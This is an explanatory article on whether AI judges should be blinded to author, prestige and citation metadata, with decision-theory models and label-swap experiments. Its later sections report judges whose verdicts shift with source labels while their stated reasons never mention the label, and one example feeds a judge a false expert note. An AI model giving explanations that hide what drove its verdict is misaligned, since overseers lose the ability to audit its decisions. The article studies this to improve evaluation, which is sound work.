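# Should AI judges be blinded to reputational and social metadata?

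## What an AI judge reads and what blinding would remove

An AI judge, or LLM judge, is a large language model (the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) used to score a piece of work or choose the better of two. The work can be a chatbot's answer, a student's essay, software or a scientific paper. The judge often also reads information about the work, such as who wrote it, how many people have cited or liked it, or what score another judge gave it. Blinding means removing some of that information before the judge reads the work. Researchers disagree about how much to remove, partly because the word "context" covers kinds of information that have little in common.

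### Forms and uses

Most AI judging takes one of two forms. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) described both in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, while looking for a cheaper substitute for human raters of chatbots. In single answer grading, the judge reads a question and one answer and returns a score, from 1 to 10 in their template. Users often add a rubric, which lists the criteria and describes what earns each mark. In pairwise comparison, the judge reads a question and two answers and picks the better one or declares a tie. Either form can include a reference solution, which Zheng and colleagues used for mathematics problems. Pairwise comparison requires many judgments when there are many competitors, because the number of pairs grows with the square of their number. Single answer grading requires fewer, but it can miss small differences between two good answers,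 and its scores may shift if the judge model changes.

The oldest use of AI judges is scoring benchmarks. In *K-Bench* (Brueckner, Patel and colleagues, 2026), three AI judges scored 1,602 attempts by nine models to fulfil requests that scientists had sent to a commercial AI agent. Developers also train models on judges' verdicts. *A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes how a judge's scores can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning, so the model drifts towards whatever the judge marks highly, and how they can decide which machine-written examples enter a training set. In products, a judge may pick the best of several draft answers before the user sees one (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, 2024), or check the conversations of agents that carry out transactions for customers, as in *Catching One in Five* (2026).

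AI review of papers is newer and has grown quickly. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 22,977 papers that reached full review at AAAI-26, a large AI conference, received one AI review alongside at least two human ones. The AI reviews gave no score or recommendation, so the people in charge still made the decision. *Same Text, Different Filename* (Popov, 2026) reports that leading economics journals adopted an AI tool, Refine.ink, in 2026 to check manuscripts before publication.

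### One prompt, field by field

An AI judge works from a prompt, the text that someone assembles and sends to the model. *Justice in Judgment* (2025) uses a simple template for paper review that contains the title, author name, affiliation, abstract, and full text. It imitates single-blind review, in which only the reviewer's identity is hidden. A conference's database could supply much more. For example, the prompt for a paper that forecasts emergency hospital admissions from weather data could include everything on file.

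| Field | What the judge might read | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | "Score from 1 to 10 for soundness, originality and clarity. Give reasons." | Task context |
| Call for papers | "Forecasting papers must report results from at least two hospitals." | Task context |
| Data notes | The hospitals' own account of how they recorded admissions | Task context |
| Title, abstract, full text | "Forecasting Emergency Admissions from Weather Data ..." | Content |
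| Author | "Elena Marsh, full professor, 140 publications" | Reputational metadata |
| Affiliation | "Massachusetts Institute of Technology" | Reputational metadata |
| Claimed expertise | "The author has advised two health ministries." | Reputational metadata |
| Origin of the text | "Written without AI assistance" | Reputational metadata |
| Attention | "212 citations, 4,300 shares" | Social metadata |
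| Earlier verdicts | "Round 1: 8/10. Two of three judges recommended acceptance." | Social metadata |

Content is the work itself. Task context is the material that sets the requirements for the work. Without the call for papers, for example, a judge can't tell that testing only one hospital falls short of what the call required. Reputational metadata is information about who or what made the work, and social metadata is information about how others received it.

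Some fields are hard to classify as either content or reputational metadata. An acknowledgements section is part of the full text but names the author's colleagues, and a phrase like "as we showed in our earlier paper" identifies the author to anyone who looks up the citation. A funding statement counts as reputational because it shows who is behind the work, yet many readers of a drug trial would want the judge to have it.

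You et al. write the basic case as *verdict = J(x, C)*, where *J* is the judge, *x* is the work and *C* is everything else in the prompt. Analyzing blinding requires splitting *C* into task context *c* and metadata *m*, which gives *verdict = J(x, c, m)*. Blinding removes all or some fields of *m* and leaves *x* and *c* unchanged.

### How metadata gets in by accident

File names can show an AI judge who wrote a text even when a team has decided to withhold author names, and few people think of a file name as part of the evidence. Popov gave three current models the same four texts under six file names, including "Document.md", "Document_from_Chen.md" and "Document_from_ChatGPT.md", and asked them to mark writing quality from 0 to 10. In the most extreme case, one judge's average mark for one text differed by 0.85 points between file names. Typical effects were nearer 0.1 to 0.2 points, but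 a difference of 0.85 would move many borderline papers over a cut-off.

Judges can also receive this metadata through logs of earlier rounds. Evaluation systems often run in stages, and the simplest way to connect the stages is to pass everything along. In the AAAI-26 system, each review stage received the prompts and results of all earlier stages, which makes sense when the last stage has to compile one review from many findings. A scoring system built the same way would show each judge the previous judge's score, which can act as an anchor, pulling the new verdict towards it. The earlier verdict can also be text. In the opening example of *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026), a judge checking a database migration also receives a false screening note attributed to an expert.

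A judge may also read pages it fetches itself. You et al. distinguish between judges that work from a fixed packet and "agentic" judges, which can open files, run code and search the web before deciding. Removing metadata from the packet does not blind an agentic judge, because a search for related work may well return a public copy of the paper under review, with its author's name and citation count. AAAI-26 reviewed papers double-blind, but its AI system could search the web when assessing a paper's significance. The organisers instructed the model to cite only published work at relevant venues, and human inspectors looked for reviews that revealed who the authors were.

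### Blinding and the tests around it

Thorough blinding is fiddly. *A Consensus-Based Framework for Relative Preference Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a basic routine of stripping identifying details from each answer, labelling the answers "Answer 1", "Answer 2" and so on, and storing the key where the judges cannot reach it. Brueckner and colleagues had more to remove because their judges could open the folders in which each model had worked. They replaced folder names with coded identifiers and deleted the names of models and companies from the text. They also withheld the cost per token (the unit of text by which companies charge), since the price alone can identify the vendor. A judge may still recognise a model or a person from the writing style, which is called re-identification, and Brueckner and colleagues treat this remaining effect as something to measure.

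A simpler approach is to leave the information in and tell the judge to disregard it. The pairwise template of Zheng and colleagues uses some of both approaches. It labels the two chatbots Assistant A and Assistant B and includes the instruction "Do not favor certain names of the assistants." Their template for grading a single answer does not include that instruction.

Researchers use one of two tests to measure how a metadata field affects verdicts. In metadata ablation, they run the same judge on the same work with and without the field, comparing *J(x, c, m)* with *J(x, c, nothing)*. In *Agents-as-Peers* (2026), for example, models grade one another's answers in random order, once with the names of the answering models visible and once with them hidden. In a label-swap test, researchers keep the field but change its content, comparing *J(x, c, m₁)* with *J(x, c, m₂)*. In *The Judge Who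 Never Admits* (2026), judges compare the same two answers twice, first with "human" on one and "LLM" on the other, then with the labels swapped. That paper's verdict shift rate is the change in how often the judge picks the first answer. Other studies compute verdict shifts differently, so their percentages aren't always comparable.

Swapping an author's name and removing it are different tests, and they can give different results. If a judge adds half a point to any paper that carries an author's name, removing the name would reveal the bonus, but swapping it for another would not. If a judge raises scores for famous authors and lowers them for obscure ones by equal amounts, a swap between the two could reveal the bias, but removing names may show no average effect when both groups are pooled. Judges also return slightly different scores when given the same prompt again, so both tests need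 repetition. Popov ran every combination of judge, text and file name 152 times.

Neither test can show whether the judge did better without the field. That requires ground truth, meaning independent evidence of whether the work is right or good, such as the known answer to a mathematics problem or an error that the experimenters planted. If verdicts move towards the truth when the judge sees the author's record, the record helped. Ground truth is often missing where people most want a judge. The requests in *K-Bench* came from live users and had no reference answers, so the scores alone can't show whether hiding the models' names made the judges more accurate. Gu and colleagues call agreement with human raters the foremost check on an AI judge, but it is a weaker check for this purpose because, if the raters also saw the names, a judge that shares their prejudices will agree with them more.

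### The case for strict blinding and the case against

*The Silent Judge* (2025) takes the strict view that a faithful judge bases its verdict on the qualities of the answer, such as correctness, clarity or creativity, and that any consistent change in verdict when only a source label changes is a sign of a shortcut. In the notation above, *J(x, c, m)* should be the same for every *m*. This view is most intuitive for something like a proof, because changing the name at the top doesn't affect whether the proof has a gap. Gu and colleagues also warn that when verdicts feed back into training, the judge's biases can grow and spread. For example, if a judge favors answers that sound authoritative, training on its verdicts can teach a model to sound that way.

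The general surveys of AI judging lean towards hiding such information from the judge, but not in every case. Gu and colleagues discuss judges that favour answers labelled "gpt-4" and conclude that the tendency "underscores the necessity of anonymous evaluation". Li, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs-as-Judges*, recommend hiding majority opinions. For model names, however, they ask for standard criteria that yield the same assessment whether or not identifying details are present, so the names could stay in the prompt and the judge would have to disregard them. For appeals to authority, they suggest checking whether the cited source supports the claim, or writing prompts that stress accuracy, but they add that these remedies for authority still need validation.

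The argument against strict blinding is that source and track record are evidence, and that a judge without this evidence will make more mistakes. In the hospital paper's case, the judge cannot visit the hospitals or recount the admissions. If the author has had three papers retracted for invented data, that bears on whether these numbers are real, and the judge cannot learn it from the text. A human editor who knew of the retractions and kept them from the reviewers would have to justify doing so.

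Recent work partly supports this side. You et al. argue that a judge confined to an incomplete packet relies on what it learned in training, and may mark down a valid approach just because it is unfamiliar. Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026), who work at an evaluation company, found in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* that what they showed a judge mattered more than which judge they used. In *LLJ Cards*, Chehbouni, Medjdoub et al. (2026) criticise evaluations that are cut off from their audience and purpose. They also object to "anonymized" evaluation, meaning setups that omit who the human annotators were or what perspective the judge model brings, not papers without author names. The missing evidence in these works is mostly source documents, constraints, test results and facts the judge could look up, all of which strict blinding, as defined here, leaves in place. So the case for giving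 a judge task context is much better documented than the case for showing it someone's job title, and an argument for the first does not carry over to the second.

The answer can therefore differ between metadata fields. A citation count may help predict a paper's influence, but it is little evidence of whether the paper's statistics are correct. An institution's name and a record of retractions are both reputational metadata, but the name is a much cruder guide to honesty.

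The purpose of the judgment matters at least as much. A benchmark is meant to find out which model is better, so a judge that can see the models' names may just report its prior opinion of them as the finding. But for a filter that decides whether to pass on medical advice, it can matter a great deal whether a dosage came from a regulator or an anonymous forum post. Popov treats the remaining choice as an economic one, in which whether a bias is worth removing depends on how much each kind of wrong decision harms the people who decide and the people they decide about. Paper review is awkward because conference organizers want one verdict to cover several things, including whether the analysis is sound, which a judge can largely determine from the text, and whether the data are real, which it often can't.

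## Theory: when hiding true information improves a verdict

A sound theorem supports the argument that a judge makes more mistakes without an author's record. If information costs nothing and the judge uses it correctly, having it can't make the judge's decisions worse on average. Anyone who wants to hide true information therefore has to identify a condition of the theorem that fails. A condition may fail for an AI judge because the judge gives the information the wrong weight, because it uses the information to answer a different question from the one on the form, or because authors change their behavior once they know the judge looks at it.

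### Why free information should help

In *Comparison of Experiments*, Blackwell (1951) used "experiment" to mean any source of data about an unknown fact. Following Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman, he called experiment A more informative than experiment B if, for any decision, a person with A can achieve every pattern of expected losses that a person with B can. He proved that A is more informative whenever someone with only A's result could turn it, perhaps by rolling dice, into a result with the same statistical properties as B's.

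Blinding is about the simplest case. If the paper on hospital admissions has "Elena Marsh, full professor" at the top, a judge can cross out that line to get the anonymous version. The judge can therefore apply any rule for marking anonymous papers to signed ones, so the best rule for signed papers is at least as good as the best rule for anonymous ones. This holds whatever is true of professors, provided the judge can really disregard the name and reach the same verdict it would have reached on the anonymous paper.

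The statistician I. J. Good proved a related result in 1967 about whether to look at evidence before deciding. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, traces the idea back to a 1931 paper by Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don’t Look Now*, explain Good's proof with an analogy about taxes. Suppose a government wants to maximize total income and has to choose one tax regime for the whole United States. If it could instead choose the best regime for each state separately, the total could not fall, because every state could always keep the national regime. A judge who decides without looking is like the government with one regime, since a single action has to serve for everything the judge might have seen. In symbols,

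*Σₚ maxₐ U(a, p) ≥ maxₐ Σₚ U(a, p)*

where *p* ranges over the things the judge might learn, *a* over the available actions, and *U(a, p)* is the expected payoff of *a* if *p* is true, multiplied by the probability of *p*.

The proof assumes that the judge updates beliefs by the rules of probability and then picks the action with the highest expected payoff. It also assumes that looking at the information uses no resources and doesn't affect any event that the action's success depends on. The guarantee holds only on average, so a true fact can still mislead the judge in a particular case.

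Ahmed and Salow list ordinary ways in which people break the first assumption, such as taking a signal at face value, wishful thinking and stubbornness. They also describe a stranger exception. A glance at an unmarked clock, whose hand can point in 60 directions, narrows its position to three neighboring values. If the hand is at 53, the glance leaves 52, 53 and 54, two of which are even, so a person who may bet on odd or even will bet on even and lose. If the hand is at an even position, the person will bet on odd and lose, so it is better not to look. This exception arises only when the observer can't tell exactly what the glance revealed. It might apply to a hunch about who wrote an anonymous text, but a judge can read a name printed in a prompt exactly, and for names the ordinary failures seem much more important.

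### Prestige as evidence

To see how much a name could be worth, and how easily a judge could waste it, it helps to put numbers on a simple case. Economists developed the necessary model for hiring. Aigner and Cain (1977), in *Statistical Theories of Discrimination in Labor Markets*, restate a theory by Edmund Phelps in which an employer sees an applicant's test score and the group the applicant belongs to. The score *y* equals true skill *q* plus random error. The employer's best estimate of skill is

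*estimate = (1 − γ) × group mean + γ × y*

where *γ*, the reliability of the test, is the variance of skill within the group divided by the variance of the scores. An employer with a perfect test ignores the group. With a useless test, everyone in the group gets the group's average. Economists call this use of a group average as evidence about an individual statistical discrimination.

For an AI judge, a paper takes the place of the applicant, and the judge's reading of the text takes the place of the test. Half the papers come from high-prestige institutions and have an average quality of +0.5, and the other half come from low-prestige institutions and average −0.5. Within each group, quality has a variance of 1, and the judge's reading adds noise that also has a variance of 1.

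For a judge who uses prestige correctly, *γ* is 1/(1 + 1), or 0.5. This judge scores a paper that reads as a 1.0 at 0.75 if it comes from a high-prestige institution and 0.25 if it doesn't, with a mean squared error of 0.5. A blind judge sees one pool of papers, in which quality has a variance of 1.25 (1 within the groups plus 0.25 between them). The best linear rule for this judge is to multiply the reading by 1.25/2.25, or about 0.556, which gives a mean squared error of about 0.556 as well. Using prestige correctly therefore cuts the error by 10% compared with this rule, although a nonlinear blind rule could do slightly better than the linear one.

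That gain is modest, considering that the groups are a full standard deviation apart. If an editor accepts every paper whose estimated quality is above zero, the name changes the decision for about 12% of papers, all of them close to the cutoff. Both judges accept half of all papers, and the average quality of the accepted ones is 0.70 with names and 0.67 without.

The gain also shrinks as the judge gets better at reading. If the noise has a variance of 0.25 instead of 1, the error is 0.2 with prestige and 0.208 without, so prestige cuts it by only 4%. A judge that can check a proof line by line, or run the code, therefore gains little from seeing the author's institution, even in theory. The case for showing names is strongest when the judge sees a two-page summary of work it can't inspect.

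### How much exaggeration the gain can survive

All of this assumed that the judge knows the true gap between the groups. Suppose instead that the judge multiplies both group means by some number *L*. At *L* = 1 the judge is right, and at *L* = 2 it treats the gap as twice its real size. With a noise variance of 1, the mean squared error becomes

*0.5 + 0.0625 (L − 1)²*

The judge's mistake about the group mean is 0.5(*L* − 1). The formula halves this mistake, and the added term is the square of the result. The judge loses its advantage over the blind judge when *L* reaches about 1.94.

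| How the judge treats prestige | Error, noisy reading (variance 1) | Error, clearer reading (variance 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't see it (best linear rule) | 0.556 | 0.208 |
| Uses the true gap (*L* = 1) | 0.500 | 0.200 |
| Doubles the gap (*L* = 2) | 0.563 | 0.210 |
| Triples the gap (*L* = 3) | 0.750 | 0.240 |
| Sees it, treats the gap as zero (*L* = 0) | 0.563 | 0.210 |

The break-even point hardly depends on how well the judge reads. For a noise variance of *s*, it lies where (*L* − 1)² = (1 + *s*)/(1.25 + *s*), which puts *L* between 1.89 and 2 for every possible *s*. In this model, names help a judge who exaggerates the gap by less than roughly a factor of two and hurt one who exaggerates it by more. In the noisy case, perfect use of prestige gains 0.056 over blinding, while tripling the gap loses 0.194, more than three times as much.

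Is a factor of two a lot? It sounds like a gross mistake, but there are easy ways to make it. One is to use the gap among all papers when judging papers that have already passed a filter. If the correct judge above screens the submissions, the high-prestige papers that survive average 0.79 and the low-prestige ones average 0.42, because the low-prestige papers had to read better to get through. The gap has fallen from 1.0 to 0.37. A later judge who still assumes a gap of 1.0 overstates it by a factor of about 2.7, even though the assumption was exactly right one stage earlier. (Adding more judges doesn't fix this if they all share the same mistaken belief, since averaging removes only errors that are independent.)

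Research on human reviewers gives some reason to doubt that people weigh information about authors correctly. In *Blinded versus Unblinded Review*, a field study of a conference, reviewers had preferences about authors that were not based on well-calibrated beliefs. In *What Do Blind Evaluations Reveal?*, Uchida (2025) asked conference reviewers to predict how papers would fare and compared their predictions with the outcomes. Mistaken beliefs about quality explained part of the gap in scores between students and more senior authors. Neither reviewers' beliefs about quality nor the other goals Uchida measured explained the gap between higher- and lower-ranked institutions, which leaves dislike of outsiders or a simple preference for top institutions as possible causes.

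Aigner and Cain were skeptical that employers' mistakes could last. A firm that overpays one group loses money to firms that don't, so competition should remove the error, unless every current and potential employer makes the same one. That exception seems relevant to AI judges because many operators use the same few models. An operator who rejects a good paper from an obscure university will also often never learn that it was good. Estimating *L* therefore requires ground truth about the real gap as well as a label-swap test.

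Ballantyne and Celniker argue in *No Peeking* that blind review should be the default in scientific peer review. The model gives one reason to agree when nobody has measured *L*. If the judge can assess the work reasonably well, blinding gives up a small possible gain to protect against a larger possible loss. This reason is weaker for a judge who can barely assess the work, because the gain from using prestige correctly then approaches 20%.

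### What the verdict is supposed to measure

Another assumption in the model is that everyone agrees on what "quality" means. But one score often has to cover several things, as with the hospital paper, and a name deserves different weight for each.

When a verdict concerns the quality of the text itself, such as the soundness of the statistical analysis, a judge that could read the text without error would have *γ* = 1 and give the author's name no weight. A name can still help with parts the judge reads badly, such as a long appendix in unfamiliar notation, but the natural remedy is to read the appendix more carefully or get a better judge.

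A judge can't tell from the text whether the hospitals' data are real, so here *γ* is close to zero and the verdict depends almost entirely on outside evidence. A record of retractions, a registered protocol or confirmation from the hospitals would help. Marsh's 140 publications are only weak evidence, and the paper's 4,300 shares are almost none, since the people who shared it couldn't check the data either.

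An editor or a company may instead want to predict future success, such as how often other researchers will cite a paper or which of two answers users will like. Institution, seniority and early attention may all predict this, partly because people pay attention to what is already famous. But if a judge is asked whether a paper is sound and uses prestige to predict its citations, the verdict may be misleading even if the prediction is completely accurate.

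The same model can be used to calculate the error this confusion causes. Suppose the two groups are equally good at statistics but differ in later citations, and the judge uses the citation averages of +0.5 and −0.5 as the group means when it estimates soundness. The formula halves the 0.5 mistake in each mean, so the judge's error is 0.5 + 0.25², or about 0.563. A blind judge has an error of 0.5, because pooling the groups loses nothing when they are equally good. The first judge does worse even though its averages were correct for citations.

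Uchida found something similar among people. The conference's review form covered significance, originality, clarity and relevance, yet most of the gap between students and senior authors came from reviewers' beliefs about other things, above all about who would give a good talk. That may be a sensible concern for a conference, but an organizer who wants good talks could ask reviewers to rate the likely talk separately, which would make it clear what they were using the names for.

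Using future success as the target can also violate Good's condition that looking at the information must not change the outcome. If a famous name gets a paper accepted at a leading venue, the acceptance itself may bring citations, which will then seem to confirm that the name was good evidence. Scoring the judge against citation counts would credit it for a prediction it helped make true. Citations are therefore a poor substitute for ground truth when deciding whether prestige deserves the weight the judge gives it.

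### How authors respond

So far we have treated the papers as fixed. But authors choose how much work to put into them, and they may choose differently if they know the judge sees their names.

Taylor and Yildirim (2011), in *Subjective Performance and the Value of Blind Evaluation*, analyze an evaluator who receives an imperfect signal of a project's quality and decides whether to accept it. Before any project arrives, the evaluator chooses between informed review, which reveals the author's ability, and blind review, but can't commit to an acceptance standard. As a result, the standard under informed review is too harsh for low-ability authors and too lenient for high-ability ones, relative to the standard that would best balance incentives against the selection of good projects. Blind review holds everyone to the same standard and often gives better incentives, but it ignores useful information.

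The prestige model illustrates why. When names are visible, a high-prestige paper needs a reading above −0.5, while a low-prestige paper needs one above +0.5. A typical high-prestige paper is then well above its cut-off and a typical low-prestige paper well below, so improving either by 0.1 raises its chance of acceptance by about 2.4 percentage points. Blinding replaces these with a single cut-off at zero, which is closer to both papers, and the same improvement then raises the chance by about 3.5 points. Blinding therefore increases the reward for a little extra work by nearly half for typical authors in both groups.

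Authors would not believe an evaluator who merely promised to be tough on star authors. They know that once a paper has arrived, their work on it is already done, and the evaluator does best to use everything known about them. Blinding makes the promise credible because an evaluator who doesn't know who wrote the paper can't break it. The operator of an AI judge is in a somewhat better position, since it can fix a prompt in advance and publish it. But if the model reacts to names despite the prompt, the operator has the same problem as a human evaluator.

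Taylor and Yildirim also find that the evaluator should prefer blind review if most authors have high ability, if acceptance is worth a lot to them, or if the signal of quality is precise. Informed review is better if ability is mostly low, acceptance is worth little, or the signal is vague. Blinding therefore seems to suit a leading conference with an accurate judge better than it suits a filter for mostly poor submissions whose judge reads them badly.

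By contrast, in the baseline model of *You should reject this paper* (2024), a top journal that evaluates economists' work repeatedly should set a lower bar for those of high status. This result is not entirely at odds with the case for blinding. Taylor and Yildirim argue that informed review shifts the standard too far, so some shift could be right. The disagreement is about whether an evaluator who sees the names would shift the standard by the right amount.

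Radzvilas, De Pretis and colleagues (2022), in *Incentives for Research Effort*, simulated authors who choose how much effort to spend and reviewers who choose how much to demand, with both groups copying whatever had worked for others. Open review increased authors' effort in a range of circumstances, although the size of the effect depended on several other factors. Their version of open review publishes everyone's name once a paper is accepted and may hide the author's name from the reviewer until then. So an argument that publicity makes authors careful is compatible with blinding the judge during evaluation.

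Showing names to the judge also gives authors a reason to work on their credentials instead of their papers. In the noisy version of the prestige model, moving from the low-prestige group to the high-prestige one adds 0.5 to a paper's score. Since the judge gives its reading of the paper a weight of only 0.5, an author would have to improve the paper by one point to gain as much. When the credential is a field like "claimed expertise", which the author fills in and nobody checks, exaggerating it is clearly easier than improving the paper.

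False claims then make the label less useful for judging all authors. If 44% of low-prestige authors claim high prestige and the judge keeps trusting the label, the judge's error rises to 0.556, no better than a blind judge's. A judge that knew about the false claims could discount the label and still learn a little from it, but would have to keep adjusting the discount as the rate of false claims changed. This is a reason to treat an affiliation that the operator has verified differently from one typed into a form, even when the words are identical.

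### Accuracy on average and equal treatment of equal work

Using prestige correctly treats equally good papers differently even without these problems, when the judge knows the true gap, the form contains the right question and nobody lies. If the judge's readings of two papers are identical but only one comes from a high-prestige institution, their scores will still be 0.5 apart. A paper whose true quality is 0.5 has an 84% chance of acceptance if it comes from a high-prestige institution and a 50% chance otherwise. With a blind judge, the chance is 69% in both cases.

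Defenders of informed judging can reply that the blind judge is unfair in another way, because it gives high-prestige papers an average score of 0.28 when their true average is 0.5 and overrates low-prestige papers by the same amount. Aigner and Cain similarly hold that a labor market discriminates against a group when the group's average pay doesn't match its average productivity. In their basic model, an employer with correct beliefs avoids this, though they add that even nondiscriminatory practices can sometimes leave equally able groups with different average pay. They also question the demand to judge people on their "own" characteristics, because a test score too places a person in a group, the people with that score, whose members differ in true ability.

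That's a good point about evidence, but it seems to miss people's objection, which is that an author can improve the paper but can't control the average quality of other papers from the same university. No rule in this model can satisfy both sides. If two groups differ on average and the reading is noisy, a judge can be right about the groups on average only by giving unequal scores to equal readings. Better reading reduces the conflict but doesn't remove it. With a noise variance of 0.25, a judge who uses prestige correctly still gives identical readings from the two groups scores that are 0.2 apart.

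A judge can treat two equally good groups unequally if it reads one group's work less reliably. Aigner and Cain cite evidence that the Scholastic Aptitude Test predicted college grades less well for Black students than for white students. Suppose both groups average zero, and the judge's reliability is 0.8 for papers in a familiar style and 0.5 for papers in an unfamiliar one. If a paper's quality reads as 2.0, the judge then scores it 1.6 in the familiar style but 1.0 in the unfamiliar one. The same adjustment raises the scores of weak papers in the unfamiliar style, so the groups' averages stay equal even though strong papers in that style are marked down more.

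Sometimes knowing the group is what makes fair treatment possible. If a judge regularly marks down authors who write in a second language by a fixed amount, someone who knows which papers are affected can add the amount back. A blind judge can't. Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, built a general theory around this thought. They start from a distance *d(x, y)* that measures how different two people are for the purpose of the task. A decision procedure *M*, which may involve chance, gives each person a set of probabilities over the possible outcomes. The procedure is fair if

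*D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)*

where *D* measures how far apart the two sets of probabilities are. People who are similar for the task must have similar chances. Treating everyone identically satisfies this trivially, so Dwork and colleagues look for the procedure that loses the least value for the decision-maker while still meeting the condition, and they show that a standard optimization method, linear programming, can find it.

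Whether the correct user of prestige passes this test depends on how the distance *d* is defined. If *d* compares papers only by their text, two identical texts are at distance zero, and giving them different chances is unfair, however accurate those chances are. If *d* compares papers by expected quality given everything known, the same difference in treatment can be fair. The theory doesn't determine which distance to use. Dwork and colleagues want the distance to be public and open to revision, and they expect a regulator or a civil rights organization to supply it in many cases. The operator of an AI judge would then have to state in advance which differences between two submissions may affect the verdict, and hardly any prompt does this explicitly.

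They also give a reason why blinding may not guarantee fairness. Removing a field does little if the rest of the file contains the same information in another form, which they call a redundant encoding. Their example is a study that predicted men's sexual orientation from their Facebook friends' profiles, without needing the field where users state it. Similarly, a paper's references, choice of dataset and laboratory equipment may reveal its authors' institution. These clues can affect the verdict even if the judge never identifies the institution or any particular person, as long as expensive equipment is associated with famous names and the judge has learned to favor papers that use it.

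## Experiments that change the author, source or expertise label

A label-swap test isolates the effect of an institution's name on a judge's scores, because the experimenter keeps the paper's text the same and changes only the prompt's description of its author. Comparing scores for papers from famous institutions with scores for other papers can't isolate this effect, because the two groups differ in many other ways.

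### How a label swap works

In a typical label-swap experiment, the prompt contains a question, two answers and two sentences, "Response 1 was written by a human author" and "Response 2 was generated by a large language model (LLM)". The second run swaps the labels but keeps the answers in the same order. A judge that ignores the labels will pick the same answer both times, apart from random variation.

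Experimenters exchange the labels and keep the answers in place because many judges favor one position. In *The Silent Judge*, GPT-4o picked the first of two stories 78 times out of 100 when the first was labeled human and the second machine-made. With the labels exchanged, it still picked the first story 62 times. The preference for the first position affects both figures, so subtracting one from the other removes most of it and leaves a difference of 16 points. An experimenter who always labels the first answer has to swap the answers instead, so that each appears in both positions.

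### Changed verdicts and net shifts

*The Judge Who Never Admits* defines the verdict shift rate in a table caption as the change in how often the judge picks the first answer, but in the text as the share of verdicts that change when the labels are swapped.

The gross and net shifts can be very different. Suppose that 20 verdicts out of 100 follow the "human" label when it moves, and 4 go the opposite way. The gross shift, the share of verdicts that changed, is 24%. The net shift is 16 percentage points, because the 4 contrary changes cancel out 4 of the others. The paper's tables evidently report net shifts, because some of the values are negative and a share can't be.

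The net shift in a judge's choices can be much smaller than the number of verdicts that changed. When *The Silent Judge* labeled one factual answer as written in 2025 and the other as written in 1950, GPT-4o picked the first answer 72 times when it had the newer date and 42 times when it had the older one. That is a net shift of 30 points, but anywhere from 30 to 86 verdicts could have changed.

Net shifts are better for showing which label a judge favors, since random changes in verdict tend to cancel. But real effects can cancel too. If a judge favored male authors for war stories and female authors for romances, its net shift for gender could be zero even though the label changed many verdicts. The favored label's winning rate is 50% plus half the net shift, so a shift of 30 points means that it wins 65% of the time, and a shift of 6 points means that it wins 53%.

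### Six judges and six kinds of label

*The Silent Judge* tested GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash as judges, with labels for origin and date. *The Judge Who Never Admits* extended the work to six judges and added labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education. Both papers used 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a dataset drawn from a Reddit forum for simple explanations, and 100 pairs of stories from LitBench, a creative writing benchmark. The judges ran at temperature zero, which removes most of the randomness from their output.

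The net shifts for the stories, in percentage points, were:

| Judge | Human over machine | 2025 over 1950 | Educated over uneducated |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 16 | 8 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 7 | 9 | 19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 45 | 31 | 35 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25 | 29 | 74 |
| Claude-3-Haiku | 25 | 71 | 65 |
| Llama3-70B | 11 | 14 | 46 |

All six judges favored the story with the human label, but by very different amounts. Gemini-2.0-Flash chose it about 54% of the time, and Gemma-3-27B about 73%. A platform that tested only one of these judges could badly misestimate the other's bias.

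On factual questions, date mattered much more than origin. GPT-4o shifted by 30 points for date and 6 for origin, Llama3-70B by 37 and 6, and Qwen3-235B by 32 and 7. The gap was smaller for Gemini-2.0-Flash, which shifted by 13 and 6. For the stories, there was no clear difference. The average shift was larger for date (28 points against about 22 for origin), but only because Claude-3-Haiku shifted by 71 points for date. Without that judge, the averages were about 20 for date and 21 for origin.

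The papers rank the origin labels, from most to least favored, as expert, human, machine and unknown. The expert label's first place rests on one judge, GPT-4o, and one set of factual questions. On those questions, GPT-4o's net shift was 18 points between "a human expert in the field" and an unknown source, compared with 7 between a plain human and an unknown source. Neither paper reports a head-to-head test of "expert" against "human". The expert label would probably win, but we don't know by how much.

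The order at the bottom of the ranking is even less certain. Across the two papers, the shifts between "machine" and "unknown" were 2 to 5 points. Even if five verdicts changed and all went the same way, chance alone would produce such agreement one time in 16. All the reported shifts favor "machine" over "unknown", which is some evidence for the order, but the effect is small enough that an operator could probably ignore it.

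Education produced the largest shift in the experiment, 74 points for Qwen3-235B, with the story by the "educated" author winning 87% of the time. The judges also tended to favor older authors, even though they favored newer texts. Gender shifts ranged only from about −6 to +4 points, and ethnicity shifts were also small and inconsistent. Developers may have trained these models not to react to gender and race while paying less attention to education and age, but the experiment didn't test that explanation.

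### What the judges' explanations leave out

Both papers also measured the cue acknowledgment rate, the share of the judge's written explanations that mention the label. In *The Silent Judge*, this rate was zero for both judges and every label. The judges' explanations cited clarity, fluency or completeness, even for choices that changed when only the label changed.

In the six-judge experiment, the judges varied more in how often their explanations mentioned the labels. No judge mentioned origin in more than 2% of its explanations. But on factual questions, Gemma-3-27B mentioned the date in 46% of its explanations and Qwen3-235B in 57%, and both models' verdicts still shifted by more than 30 points. Qwen3-235B mentioned education in 76% of its explanations for factual questions but only 13% of those for stories, where education had its largest effect.

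A judge's explanations can also mention a label that has little net effect. Ethnicity appeared in 46% of Qwen3-235B's explanations of factual verdicts, but the net shift from ethnicity was only 3 points. An operator who searched the explanations for signs of bias would have missed most of the origin effect and flagged ethnicity with little reason.

The title's claim that judges never admit their shortcuts is a bit strong, even apart from the exceptions. The prompt template puts the chosen answer before a brief reason, so a judge that follows this order explains a verdict it has already given. The template also includes no question about whether the label affected the verdict. Low acknowledgment rates are good evidence that explanations are a poor audit tool, but weaker evidence about what a judge would report if asked directly or required to give its reasons before deciding.

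### Naming the author's country

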